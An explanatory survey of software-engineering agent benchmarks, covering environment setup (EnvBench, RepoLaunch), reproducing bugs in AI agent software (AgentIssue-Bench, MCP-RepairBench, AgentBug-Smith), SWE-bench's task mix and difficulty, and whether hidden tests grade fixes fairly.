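Benchmark builders can discard projects that fail to install, but an agent at work has to install the project it is given. EnvBench, a benchmark by Eliseeva and colleagues, tests this ability on 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin. The agent has to write a script that installs each repository. For Python, the script succeeds if a checking program finds no missing packages, and for Java and Kotlin, the code has to compile.

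The best agent, which used GPT-4o and could run any command, succeeded on 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin ones. These figures are low partly because the researchers had already removed the repositories that a simple fixed script could install, which were 62 of 391 in Python and 309 of 977 in Java or Kotlin. If the agent could have handled all of those too, its success rates would have been about 21% and 52%.

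The researchers also wrote scripts by hand for 30 of the Python repositories. By the strict standard of no missing packages, these expert-written scripts succeeded on 66.7% of them, while the best automatic method succeeded on 10%.

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. Driven by Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch built 90.8% of 152 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two similar benchmarks. Those tasks are easier than a random sample, though, because the benchmarks' makers had already got each one to run. Li and colleagues also cite GitTaskBench, in which agents start from the bare repository. In 65% of cases, the agents failed to build an environment and so could not begin the task. SWE-bench and most of its successors give the agent a finished environment, so their resolution rates don't measure this part of a developer's work.

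### What automation changes

Automation has allowed benchmarks to include many more repositories. SWE-bench covers 12, Vergopoulos and colleagues drew 885 tasks from 366, and SWE-rebench V2 covers 3,617. Spending 18 hours on each of those 3,617 repositories would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The automatic systems still favour software that is easy to install and test. SetUpAgent rejects a project if more than 5% of its tests fail, whatever the reason. SWE-rebench V2 requires each project to fit in one container, which rules out systems that depend on a separate database, a message queue or several cooperating services. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five applications that SetUpAgent had failed to install. Three described no way to run the tests except by starting containers, which SetUpAgent cannot do, and four had their installation instructions two or more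 links away on the web. *EnvAgent* (2026) warns that hand-built benchmarks may leave out repositories with complex or changing builds, and the automatic ones evidently leave them out too.

RepoLaunch stops any command after 30 minutes, and timeouts and lack of memory are among its main causes of failure. Li and colleagues say that more time and bigger machines would solve most of these cases. RepoLaunch succeeded most often on small repositories, which tend to have simple settings, and on very large ones, which tend to have good documentation. It failed more often on mid-sized projects, which are complicated but less carefully maintained.

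Better models and larger budgets should recover many of these projects, but they cannot recover tasks with flaky tests, because grading requires tests that give the same result every time. A bug that depends on timing, such as two parts of a program writing to the same file at once, often appears only in some runs. If the developers' test for it also passes in some runs and fails in others, the repeated runs will rule out the task even if the project installed correctly.

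Li and colleagues' counts also suggest that installation is no longer the stage where the most tasks are lost if the builder uses a strong agent. Of the 3,320 Linux tasks that reached this stage, the agents produced a working build and a usable test parser for 2,418, a loss of 27%. Only 1,077 of those had a test that went from fail to pass, a further loss of 55%. The researchers attribute most of this second loss to the pull requests, many of which contain no such test. When they ran the same procedure on tasks from hand-checked benchmarks, 91.5% passed the final check.

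## Why could only 50 of 201 issues in AI agent software be reproduced?

Most of the software discussed so far gives the same result every time it runs in the same environment. AI agent software often doesn't, because it relies partly on a language model that another company runs and may change. The software around the model, called the scaffold, does things like store the conversation, and users report its bugs on GitHub like any others. Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark from such reports, AgentIssue-Bench, described in *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* They could reproduce only 50 of the 201 issues they started with.

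### How the researchers chose the 201 issues

In February 2025, Rahardja and colleagues searched GitHub for "AI agents" and collected 50 repositories. They removed those that were not agent systems, such as reading lists and tutorials, and kept only projects with more than 1,000 stars and 30 issues. This left 16 systems, including MetaGPT, AutoGen, CrewAI and the repair agent SWE-agent.

An issue from these projects had to meet three conditions:

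- The developers had closed it with a patch.
- The description was clear, and it neither gave away the fix nor suggested a wrong one.
- It described only one problem.

The researchers could reproduce 25% of 201 clearly written reports with known fixes. Those 50 issues would be a much smaller share of everything users reported. The researchers don't report how many issues the 16 projects had in total, but MetaGPT alone had more than 800 by May 2025.

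Rahardja and colleagues wrote the tests themselves and did not require any from the developers, so they could keep issues that SWE-bench's filters would have removed for lack of a test.

### Three steps and 500 hours

The researchers put each of the 201 issues through the same procedure:

1. They installed the agent system at the base commit and wrote a test script from the issue description. If they could not observe the behaviour that the user had described, they dropped the issue.
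2. They ran the same script on the version with the developers' patch and kept the issue only if the failure disappeared.
3. They repeated both steps three times and dropped any issue whose results varied.

Trying to reproduce the 201 issues took about 500 person-hours, or 2.5 hours for each issue tried and ten for each of the 50 kept. Participants earned $15 an hour, so a finished task cost about $150 in wages.

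Rahardja and colleagues worked on the issues one at a time and wrote the missing tests, but still reproduced only a quarter of the issues. SWE-bench kept a similar share of its candidates in its execution checks (20.1%), but its builders spent far less effort on each one.

### Why the other 151 failed

Rahardja and colleagues give four reasons but do not count how many issues each one removed. Model replies vary, outside services had changed, some descriptions lacked the steps needed to trigger the problem, and some systems would not install or failed differently from how the user had described.

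A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a bug that appears only after a particular reply can be hard to reproduce. In one issue, a user ran a MetaGPT script to make agents debate artificial general intelligence. Google's Gemini model flagged the request as possibly harmful and blocked it. MetaGPT had no code to handle this, so it crashed. A tester using the real model can reproduce the crash only if Gemini blocks the same harmless request again.

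The repeated runs make reproduction harder. If a bug appears after 90% of the model's replies, the chance that it appears in three runs in a row is 0.9³, or 73%. If it appears after half of the replies, the chance is 12.5%. The repeats are necessary for a fair test, but they favour bugs that appear every time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bugs that appear only after a particular model reply. They collected 32,373 issues from the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI and the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (from Google). They then read the 3,037 bug reports that involved a model call and had enough discussion to judge, and found 255 such bugs (8.4%).

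In 108 of the 255, the agent gave a wrong result without any error message. For example, a user had Codex edit several files in a Java project. When the conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a short summary that left out those edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started, and waited for the user. To reproduce this, a tester would need a similarly long conversation, a workspace in the same state and a model that reacts the same way. The tester would also have to read the conversation to notice the mistake.

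If 8.4% of the 201 issues were of this kind, that would be about 17 issues, far fewer than the 151 that could not be reproduced. Varying replies probably prevented more reproductions than that, because an agent may also need several unpredictable steps to reach an ordinary bug. Still, the other three reasons seem to account for many of the failures.

Outside services can change in ways that testers cannot undo. A user of the agent framework CAMEL searched Wikipedia for KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, and got the summary for KAIST, one in South Korea. Wikipedia's search interface had changed the name, and the developers fixed the bug by turning off automatic suggestions. If Wikipedia improved its suggestions, the old code would return the right page and a test for the bug would no longer fail. In another case, CrewAI sent OpenAI's o1-preview a setting called `stop`, which the model rejected.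 A tester can reproduce that error only while OpenAI offers the model and still rejects the setting. Some benchmark builders install packages by cut-off date, which restores old versions of libraries but not of outside services.

Even some reports that met the condition of a clear description give a tester little to check. One ChatDev user wrote, "Can't do anything with 3.5 turbo. The code it makes is brutal," and asked for support for GPT-4 Turbo. A test can check whether ChatDev accepts the newer model's name, but it can hardly check the complaint about quality.

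### Which kinds of issue survived

Before building the benchmark, Rahardja and colleagues sorted the 201 issues into six categories. The table below shows this classification and the number of benchmark tasks in each category, both from the first version of the paper (May 2025). That version doesn't include a count of benchmark tasks for model-provider issues, so the figure of 2 is 50 minus the tasks in the other categories.

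| Category | Typical problem | Issues before | Tasks after | Retention rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The system sends a setting that the model doesn't accept | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Model operation | The system mishandles a reply or exceeds the length limit | 64 | 11 | 17% |
| Tools | The system calls a search tool wrongly | 37 | 9 | 24% |
| Memory | The system loses part of the conversation | 29 | 8 | 28% |
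| Utilities | The interface or a settings file fails | 42 | 14 | 33% |
| Workflow | The agent hangs or repeats itself | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| All | | 201 | 50 | 25% |

The benchmark covers all six categories of agent issue, which is why the researchers call it representative, but it doesn't keep their proportions. Model operation makes up 32% of the 201 issues but 22% of the 50 tasks, while utilities, which have little to do with AI, rise from 21% to 28%. The researchers reproduced 13 of the 79 issues (16%) in the two categories that concern the model most directly, and 37 of the other 122 (30%).

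These numbers are small. Even if every issue had the same odds of being reproduced, differences this large between the six categories would arise by chance about one time in five (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.2). The pattern does fit the reasons that Rahardja and colleagues give for why issues could not be reproduced, with one exception. They cite workflow errors as an example of bugs that are hard to reproduce because the model's replies vary, yet workflow issues were reproduced most often. Some workflow bugs may lie in ordinary scheduling code. In one CrewAI issue, a step failed whenever it had to wait for several parallel steps, which should not depend on the model's wording.

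The category shares also can't show which kinds of bug were lost within each category. If only the memory bugs that appear on every run could be reproduced, the benchmark lacks intermittent memory bugs, even though its share of memory tasks looks about right.

### What the repair agents scored

Rahardja and colleagues tested three repair agents with two models from 2024 and ran every combination three times. They also compared each plausible patch with the developers' fix by hand and counted it as correct only if the two were equivalent. These are the averages in the first version:

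| Agent | Model | Plausible patches | Correct patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 18.67% | 6.00% |
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.67% | 8.67% |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4o | 12.67% | 4.67% |
| AutoCodeRover | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.33% | 12.67% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 5.33% | 3.33% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.67% | 6.67% |

Agents produced correct patches for 3.33 to 12.67% of the issues in AgentIssue-Bench. The researchers compare this with the 23.20 to 50.80% that the same agents reached on conventional software in SWE-bench. But SWE-bench counts plausible patches, and the agents produced those for 5.33 to 18.67% of the issues in AgentIssue-Bench, so the gap is smaller but still large. Part of it may come from the size of the fixes, since the developers' patches in AgentIssue-Bench change 66 lines on average, about twice as many as in SWE-bench.

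At least one agent solved 15 of the 50 tasks, and eight of those 15 were utility issues. Dependency problems were also relatively easy, probably because their error messages name the missing library. The agents did much worse on bugs in how the system deals with a model. One agent's patch for the CrewAI bug with the `stop` setting passed the setting to the models that reject it, which made the problem worse. Because utility issues are over-represented, the benchmark is slightly easier than the original 201 issues. If each category had its original weight, the share of tasks solved by at least one agent would fall from 30% to about 27%, assuming that the surviving tasks are typical of their category.

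In the final version of the paper, from October 2025, Rahardja and colleagues reported lower scores, with agents resolving only 0.67 to 4.67% of the tasks. The abstract for the NeurIPS conference has the same range, and neither abstract explains the drop. The number of tasks (50) and the hours (500) did not change. The lowest score is consistent with the original design, since one success in 150 attempts is 0.67%. The highest score fell from the equivalent of 19 successes in 150 attempts to 7. Stricter judgement of which patches count as correct, revised tests or a different set of agents could have caused the drop.

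Published descriptions of the benchmark also differ on its size. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, describes AgentIssue-Bench as 43 bugs that took 150 hours to reproduce, whereas the original reports 50 tasks and 500 hours. The later paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Replacing outside services with stand-ins

Early collections of agent bugs were all small. *SelfHeal* (2026) introduced AgentDefect, which has 37 bugs from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular libraries for building agents. Later benchmark builders avoided much of the trouble with outside services by replacing them with small programs that return fixed responses.

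MCP-RepairBench, by Taraghi and colleagues, has 60 tasks from 25 repositories of MCP servers. One task comes from a server that manages advertisements on Meta's platforms. The old code sent requests in a format that Meta's service rejected. The test runs the project's real code but sends the request to a local stand-in, which rejects the faulty format and accepts a valid one. The test needs no Meta account and will keep working if Meta changes its service.

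MCP servers are also easier to test than whole agent systems. A server usually receives requests from a model and doesn't have to query one, so a test can send it a fixed request. The researchers ran each test five times on the old code and five times on the fixed code, without internet access, and got the expected result in all 600 runs.

Taraghi and colleagues had 220 issues with verified fixes, but they did not try to reproduce them all. They picked 60 that were clear, well documented and different from one another. When a candidate proved unusable, they replaced it with another from the pool:

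| Reason for replacing a candidate | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The repository went offline after the researchers had collected its issues | 9 |
| The fix contained several unrelated changes | 1 |
| The fix duplicated that of another task | 2 |
| The description was too vague without comments that revealed the solution | 3 |
| The developers' fix did not solve the problem | 1 |

Taraghi and colleagues examined 76 candidates closely and kept 79%, more than three times the rate for AgentIssue-Bench. They didn't test the other 144 issues. The two rates aren't comparable, because they had already looked for reproducible issues and treated dependence on outside services as a risk.

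The selection affected the mix of tasks. In Taraghi and colleagues' earlier collection of 197 MCP repairs, 19 (about 10%) concerned the connection to an outside service. MCP-RepairBench has one such task out of 60, although the researchers added candidates specifically to cover this area. Startup and environment problems make up 40% of its tasks, compared with 22% of the earlier repairs. The researchers state that the benchmark does not estimate how common each kind of bug is.

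The researchers' own repair agent, which has special tools for inspecting MCP servers, solved 34 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt with GPT-5.4-mini. A simpler agent with the same model and limits solved 18. Within three attempts, the researchers' agent solved 41 and the simpler one solved 26.

Much of that difference may come from test feedback rather than the special tools. The researchers' agent could submit a patch to the hidden test up to eight times per attempt and read the output after each failure, while the simpler agent got no feedback. Of the 34 successful patches, 17 passed on the first submission, close to the simpler agent's 18. Agents on SWE-bench do not see hidden test results, so 18 of 60 (30%) is the better figure to compare with a SWE-bench score.

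Newer models do much better on these tasks. In an exploratory run, a simple agent using GPT-4.1-mini, a model from April 2025, solved one of the 60 tasks, even with looser limits than GPT-5.4-mini later had. With the researchers' own agent, GPT-4.1-mini solved 15 on the first attempt, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Both are small, cheap models, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably score higher.

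### Automating the reproduction

AgentBug-Smith, the system that Cheng and colleagues presented in September 2026, automates the work that took people 500 hours for AgentIssue-Bench. It first uses a language model to find agent projects on GitHub and pick out issues whose fix changed the scaffold, excluding utility issues. It then builds a container in which calls to a model go to a local stand-in.

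Finally, a model reads the issue, the code and the developers' patch, and writes a test that must fail before the fix and pass after it. The test may replace the agent's model or the network with a stand-in, but it has to run the code that contains the bug. This step is needed because only 47% of the issues had a fix that came with a test.

Sometimes the system has to correct the test and the container together. In the agent framework AgentScope, an agent crashed when it lost its connection to a monitoring program. The system tried 25 versions of a test, and each one failed before and after the fix. The container was loading an installed copy of AgentScope instead of the code the fix had changed, and the test was checking the wrong behaviour. The system solved the problem when it rewrote the test and the container at the same time.

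Cheng and colleagues compared AgentBug-Smith with two systems for general software, SWE-Factory and the one behind SWE-bench-Live, on the same 225 issues.

| Model | AgentBug-Smith | SWE-Factory | SWE-bench-Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45 (20.0%) | 21 (9.3%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 (20.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 (28.0%) | 31 (13.8%) | 1 (0.4%) |

SWE-Factory reached 40.1% with GPT-4.1-mini on well-known conventional projects, compared with 9.3% for the same model on agent software, so agent software seems harder to reproduce. SWE-Factory and the SWE-bench-Live system only reproduced issues whose fix came with a test, but about half of the issues AgentBug-Smith reproduced had no such test. Across all three models, AgentBug-Smith reproduced 75 different issues, a third of the total. The researchers checked the tests by hand and found that 74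 triggered the reported failure.

AgentBug-Smith cost between $0.56 and $2.44 per issue, depending on the model. Even at the highest rate, a reproduced bug cost about $9, compared with $150 in wages per task in AgentIssue-Bench.

Across the three models, 521 runs failed. The environment alone caused 432 of these failures (83%), through problems such as a missing dependency, a faulty container recipe or a full disk. The test alone caused 65, and the test and the environment together caused 24. With stand-ins for the model and the services, most of the remaining problems are the same as for any old software. Faulty tests may be more common than these counts suggest, since a project that fails to install never reaches the testing stage.

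Cheng and colleagues then used the system to build Live-Harness-Bench, a set of 200 bugs, some reported as recently as August 2026. They plan to keep adding bugs. The best agent they tested, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1-mini, produced plausible patches for 19.5% of the bugs and correct ones for 9.0%. OpenHands reached 17.5% and 8.5%, and AutoCodeRover 6.0% and 3.5%. We can infer little about current agents from these scores, because GPT-4.1-mini was already more than a year old. As in AgentIssue-Bench, "correct" means equivalent to the developers' patch, so a good fix that works differently could count as wrong.

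Stand-ins work well for bugs in how the scaffold handles a reply. For the MetaGPT crash, a stand-in can return a blocked response every time. Stand-ins are less useful when the fix is meant to change what the model writes. Users of GPT Researcher, an agent that writes reports, found that the introduction and conclusion stayed in English even when they had chosen Japanese. The developers fixed this by adding the language to the prompts. A test with a stand-in can check that the prompt includes the language, but checking that the introduction comes out in Japanese requires a real model, whose replies may differ between runs.

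## Which projects, languages and kinds of issue do the benchmarks contain?

SWE-bench's filters left a very uneven mix of projects. Django supplied 850 of the 2,294 tasks, more than the next three projects together, and the five projects with the most tasks supplied 80%. The table uses Jimenez and colleagues' counts for each repository.

| Project | Purpose | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed by the fix |
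| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Django | Building websites | 850 | 37.1% | 18.5 |
| SymPy | Algebra | 386 | 16.8% | 36.3 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 229 | 10.0% | 44.0 |
| Sphinx | Writing documentation | 187 | 8.2% | 30.6 |
| Matplotlib | Plotting | 184 | 8.0% | 58.9 |
| pytest | Testing | 119 | 5.2% | 24.5 |
| xarray | Labelled data tables | 110 | 4.8% | 124.8 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 95 | 4.1% | 36.0 |
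| Pylint | Checking code | 57 | 2.5% | 36.0 |
| Requests | Fetching web pages | 44 | 1.9% | 25.5 |
| seaborn | Plotting | 22 | 1.0% | 30.1 |
| Flask | Building small websites | 11 | 0.5% | 35.4 |

All 12 projects are Python tools that programmers use to build other software. None is a phone app, a game or a company system. Django's reference patches are the shortest on average. The average patch across the other 11 projects changes more than 40 lines, so Django's large share of the issues lowers the average for the whole benchmark.

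In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the 500 screened tasks are spread even more unevenly across projects. Django accounts for nearly half of them, the five projects with the most tasks for over 80%, and the five with the fewest for about 8%.

Most of their figures are correct, but they make two errors. They say the original benchmark has 1,600 tasks, but it has 2,294, and OpenAI's annotators screened a random 1,699 of them. They also say that half of the Verified issues date from 2020 or earlier, but in the heading for that passage they write "before 2020", which is a stronger claim. Jimenez and colleagues give the year of 2,140 tasks in the full benchmark. Of these, 1,118 (52%) date from 2020 or earlier, but only 691 (32%) from before 2020.

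The oldest Verified issues were about 12 years old in 2025. An issue from 2019 concerns moving a Django project from Python 2 to Python 3, a problem that few developers still have. Brand and Denain add that the benchmark has little code using newer Python features, such as type hints, which state what kind of value a function expects.

### Short fixes, mostly for bugs

Annotators estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task in Verified. They put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks at more than four hours. Brand and Denain found that the developers' fixes averaged 5 changed lines in the shortest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

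The time estimates may be too low. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that they assume an engineer who can find the solution. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four of those were estimated to take under 15 minutes, but they took the engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but the ranking of tasks by difficulty is probably more reliable than the estimated times.

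The screening for Verified removed most of the long tasks. OpenAI estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, so about 377 of the 1,699 screened tasks would take an hour or more. Verified has only 45 of these, although OpenAI kept as many as it could. That is about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 34% of the shorter ones. Annotators rejected tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, and both problems are probably more common in tasks that need larger changes.

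Most Verified tasks are bug fixes. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classified 87% as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). For the full benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues counted the labels that maintainers had attached to the issues. Of the 648 labels for bugs, regressions (features that stopped working) or feature requests, 167 (26%) were for feature requests. The screening seems to have removed feature requests more often than bugs, though labels are a rough guide because many issues have none and some have several.

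### How newer benchmarks differ

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured several benchmarks in the same way, leaving out changes to tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Median files changed | Median lines changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,000 | 156 | 2 | 24 |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 11 | 4 | 94 |
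| CropChat | 242 | 61 | 7 | 337 |

The first three benchmarks come from GitHub issues or pull requests. Lu and colleagues built CropChat from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. A program grouped the conversations and code changes that belonged to one goal, and a model wrote a task description from each group. The researchers kept only work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines outside the tests, so the large fixes don't show that developers usually ask for changes of this size.

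In 57.9% of CropChat's tasks, the developer's own change did not touch a test file. SWE-bench's filter for test changes would have excluded all of these tasks, so Lu and colleagues had a model write new tests.

SWE-bench is entirely in Python, while CropChat is 46% TypeScript, 26% Go and 7% Python. CropChat's shares depend heavily on whose sessions the researchers could get. One Go repository, apparently the code of the tool that recorded the sessions, supplied 46 of the 64 Go tasks.

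Benchmark builders who write their own tasks can choose the mix of languages. Engineers wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, and *MemTrace* (2026) lists 34 in Python, 35 in TypeScript, 34 in Go and five each in JavaScript and Rust. The mix still leaves out Java, C++ and C#.

### Why the mix matters for a score

A resolution rate is an average over the tasks in the benchmark, so it depends on how many tasks of each kind there are:

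overall rate = (share of kind A × rate on kind A) + (share of kind B × rate on kind B) + …

In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, published results on Verified, grouped by estimated time. All models in this table ran in the same simple scaffold.

| Estimated time | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 93% | 98% |
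| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 74% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| All | 500 | 69.0% | 88.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-5 resolved about 73% of the tasks under an hour and 27% of the longer ones. If 22% of the tasks took over an hour, as in the original benchmark, its score would fall from 69% to about 63%. If half did, it would fall to about 50%. Claude Opus 5 would score about 96% and 94% in those two cases, so the mix of short and long tasks now has little effect on the strongest models' scores. This calculation assumes that the 45 long tasks in Verified are typical of long tasks, which may be wrong because most of the other long tasks failed the screening.

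The mix of projects can also change which model looks better. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of issues when given the right files, compared with 3.97% for SWE-Llama 13b. On SymPy alone, SWE-Llama was ahead, with 3.01% against 1.94%, but the difference is only a handful of issues and could be chance. Projects also differ in how often a model may need to read images. About 32% of Matplotlib's issues include an image, compared with 2% in the whole benchmark.

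### What makes an issue hard for an agent

Time estimates show how hard a task looks to people, whereas *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) tests which measurable properties predict whether an agent succeeds. It uses CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of about 51,000 tasks with up to eight recorded attempts at each, all by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the OpenHands scaffold. Excluding tasks with an unsuitable patch format or a repository that could not be matched on GitHub left 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. The agent solved 49.8% of these on every attempt and 32.5% on none.

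For each task, the researchers calculated 54 properties of the reference patch, the repository and the issue text. These include the number of deleted lines and separate blocks of changes in the patch, the number of files and folders in the repository, and the length and grammar of the issue text, such as the number of pronouns per sentence. They trained a program on 80% of the tasks and had it predict, for the other 20%, whether the agent had succeeded at least once.

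The predictions were measured by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Properties the program could use | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Issue text only | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Reference patch only | 0.846 |
| Repository and patch | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

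The three properties most useful for predicting success all describe the patch: the number of deleted lines, the number of separate blocks, and the distance between those blocks. Success was less likely when these were higher. Among the repository properties, the number of top-level folders mattered most, and more folders also meant less success. The median fix in Verified changes seven lines in one file, so its tasks are at the easy end by these measures. Al-Haque and Johnson warn that a benchmark full of compact patches under-represents changes to several parts of the code at once, and that this can't be seen from the overall score.

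Clear reports may still matter despite the weak result for the issue text, because the researchers measured grammar, and a grammatically simple report can omit a fact that the agent needs. The text also mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. In 70% of those, at least one property of the text was among the five properties that most influenced the prediction, compared with 27% of the easiest tasks and 7% of the hardest.

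There is more reason to be cautious about the repository result, because the researchers divided the tasks at random, so most repositories probably had tasks in both the training and the test part. A repository's size and number of folders can then identify it, and the program may have learned how often the agent succeeded in each repository without learning why. A test on repositories left out of the training part would show whether this happened.

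Most of the study's tasks also did not start as GitHub issues. At least 79% come from SWE-smith, a collection made by planting bugs in working code. At most 9,764 are real issues, from SWE-rebench. Al-Haque and Johnson analyse the two together, so part of their method's predictive power may come from distinguishing planted bugs from real ones. They acknowledge that another agent might find different tasks hard. Their method also needs the reference patch, so it can sort an existing benchmark's tasks by difficulty but can't predict how hard an unsolved issue will be.

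### What developers ask of agents

The benchmarks consist almost entirely of requests to change code. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares the tasks in SWE-bench Pro with 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent in programs made by JetBrains, a company that sells code editors and employs the researchers. They used only the users' messages, about 14,000, and had a language model assign each one to one of 16 types. They classified the SWE-bench Pro tasks in the same way.

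| Type of request | JetBrains messages | SWE-bench Pro tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix | 25.9% | 39.1% |
| New feature | 18.9% | 54.7% |
| Everything else | 55.2% | 6.2% |

The other types include planning a change, reviewing code, running commands and refactoring. In sessions with at least three user messages, 6.1% of messages asked the agent to explain the project's code and 9.7% were general programming questions. Users often switched between types, for example from a feature request to a question about how the existing code behaves.

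This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it compares individual messages with whole tasks. A developer who asks for a feature, then a plan, then a review has sent three messages of different types about one piece of work. The counts also give a one-line question the same weight as a request that takes the agent an hour. In 50.9% of the sessions, the user sent only one message, and SWE-bench also presents each task in a single message.

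The labels are uncertain too. When the researchers had three models classify the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average, and the researchers had no correct answers to check them against.

The larger limitation is that the sessions come from one company's users. Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to three public collections and got a different mix of requests each time. One was *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which has about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers and is the source of the CropChat tasks. In its longer sessions, the most common requests were to run commands and to plan. SpecStory, another of the three, was closest to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning.

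### Does a benchmark have to mirror real work?

Slinko and colleagues conclude from these differences that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone. They propose that builders name the intended use, measure what people ask for in that use, and match the benchmark to it. By that standard, SWE-bench can leave out planning and code review as long as people read its score as a measure of issue repair. Brand and Denain similarly wrote in 2025 that a near-perfect score on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories by themselves.

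An experiment by Slinko and colleagues gives this reply some support. They split the descriptions of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages each, so that the agent learned the requirements step by step, as it might from a real user. Costs roughly doubled for the four models they tested, but resolution rates did not change in a consistent direction. The researchers ran each version only three times and did no significance tests, but the single-message format does not seem to distort measured repair ability much, even though many real conversations are different.

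A benchmark's results support a claimed use only if that use is as narrow as the benchmark's tasks. The original SWE-bench paper is titled "SWE-bench: Can Language Models Resolve Real-World GitHub Issues?" The full benchmark tests this only for merged, tested fixes in 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified only for the clearest and mostly shortest of those fixes.

Matching the most common requests is also not always the right goal. Slinko and colleagues point out that it would leave out rare requests with serious consequences, such as commands that delete data or reviews of security-critical code. They recommend testing and scoring those separately.

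## Do a project's own tests grade a fix fairly?

When developers write a test for a bug fix, they only need to confirm that their own change works. The test often also checks the function names, error messages and return values they chose. In a benchmark, the same test has to grade fixes by agents that never saw those choices. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails.

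Tests can miss that standard in two ways. A false failure is a correct patch that fails the hidden tests, usually because they check something the issue doesn't mention. A false pass is an incorrect patch that passes because the tests check too little. False failures lower the resolution rate and false passes raise it. The rate also rises when the issue text contains the solution, because the agent can then submit a correct patch without having to work it out.

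### "Sample" or "Sample.app"

One SWE-bench Pro task comes from vuls, a program that looks for known security holes in installed software. The agent has to make vuls list the applications on a Mac. Each application sits in a folder such as `/System/Applications/Sample.app`, and a file inside the folder gives the application's name. In the hidden test that name is unreadable, and the test expects `Sample` instead.

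The instruction told agents to keep names exactly as macOS returned them and to trim only whitespace. It didn't tell them to remove the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and scaffold on the task, and none passed. Two of them used the folder's name and reported `Sample.app`.

The developers' code removes `.app/Contents/Info.plist` from the end of the file's path and keeps the last part of what remains, and the test expects that code's output, `Sample`. This is arguably the nicer result, but an agent that followed the instruction closely had no reason to choose it. After Dan and colleagues added a phrase about removing the ending, all five systems they tested solved the task, so the programming was not what had made it difficult.

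The builders of SWE-bench Pro added written requirements to each issue to prevent such cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that they still acknowledged the tests can reject valid alternatives.

### What the tests check beyond the issue

Four tasks from SWE-bench show the usual forms of the problem.

| Task | What the issue asks for | What the hidden tests also require |
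| --- | --- | --- |
| pylint-4551 | Show Python's type hints in class diagrams | A function named `get_annotation` |
| django-16667 | Stop a date field from crashing on a huge year | The return value `"0-0-0"` |
| django-15869 | Mark the template filter `length_is` as outdated | A warning with exact wording |
| sympy-18199 | Add a missing root to the results of `nthroot_mod` | Fixes for two other issues |

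In the Pylint task, the test file imports `get_annotation`, a helper function that the developers happened to write. If a patch doesn't include a function with that name, the whole file stops with an `ImportError`. The import also fails on the base commit, so SWE-bench's check for missing names should have removed this task, but the task is in Verified.

Django's date field already returns the submitted values for other kinds of invalid date. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a fix doing the same for a huge year would stop the crash but fail the project's tests. For `length_is`, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports that human annotators judged the test inadequate because a correct warning with different wording would fail.

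In the SymPy task, correct fixes fail for a different reason. The developers' pull request fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic. SWE-bench's script normally joins the text of all the issues a pull request fixes, but this task includes only the last one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. It calls tests that require a particular implementation detail "narrow" and tests that check features the task doesn't describe "wide".

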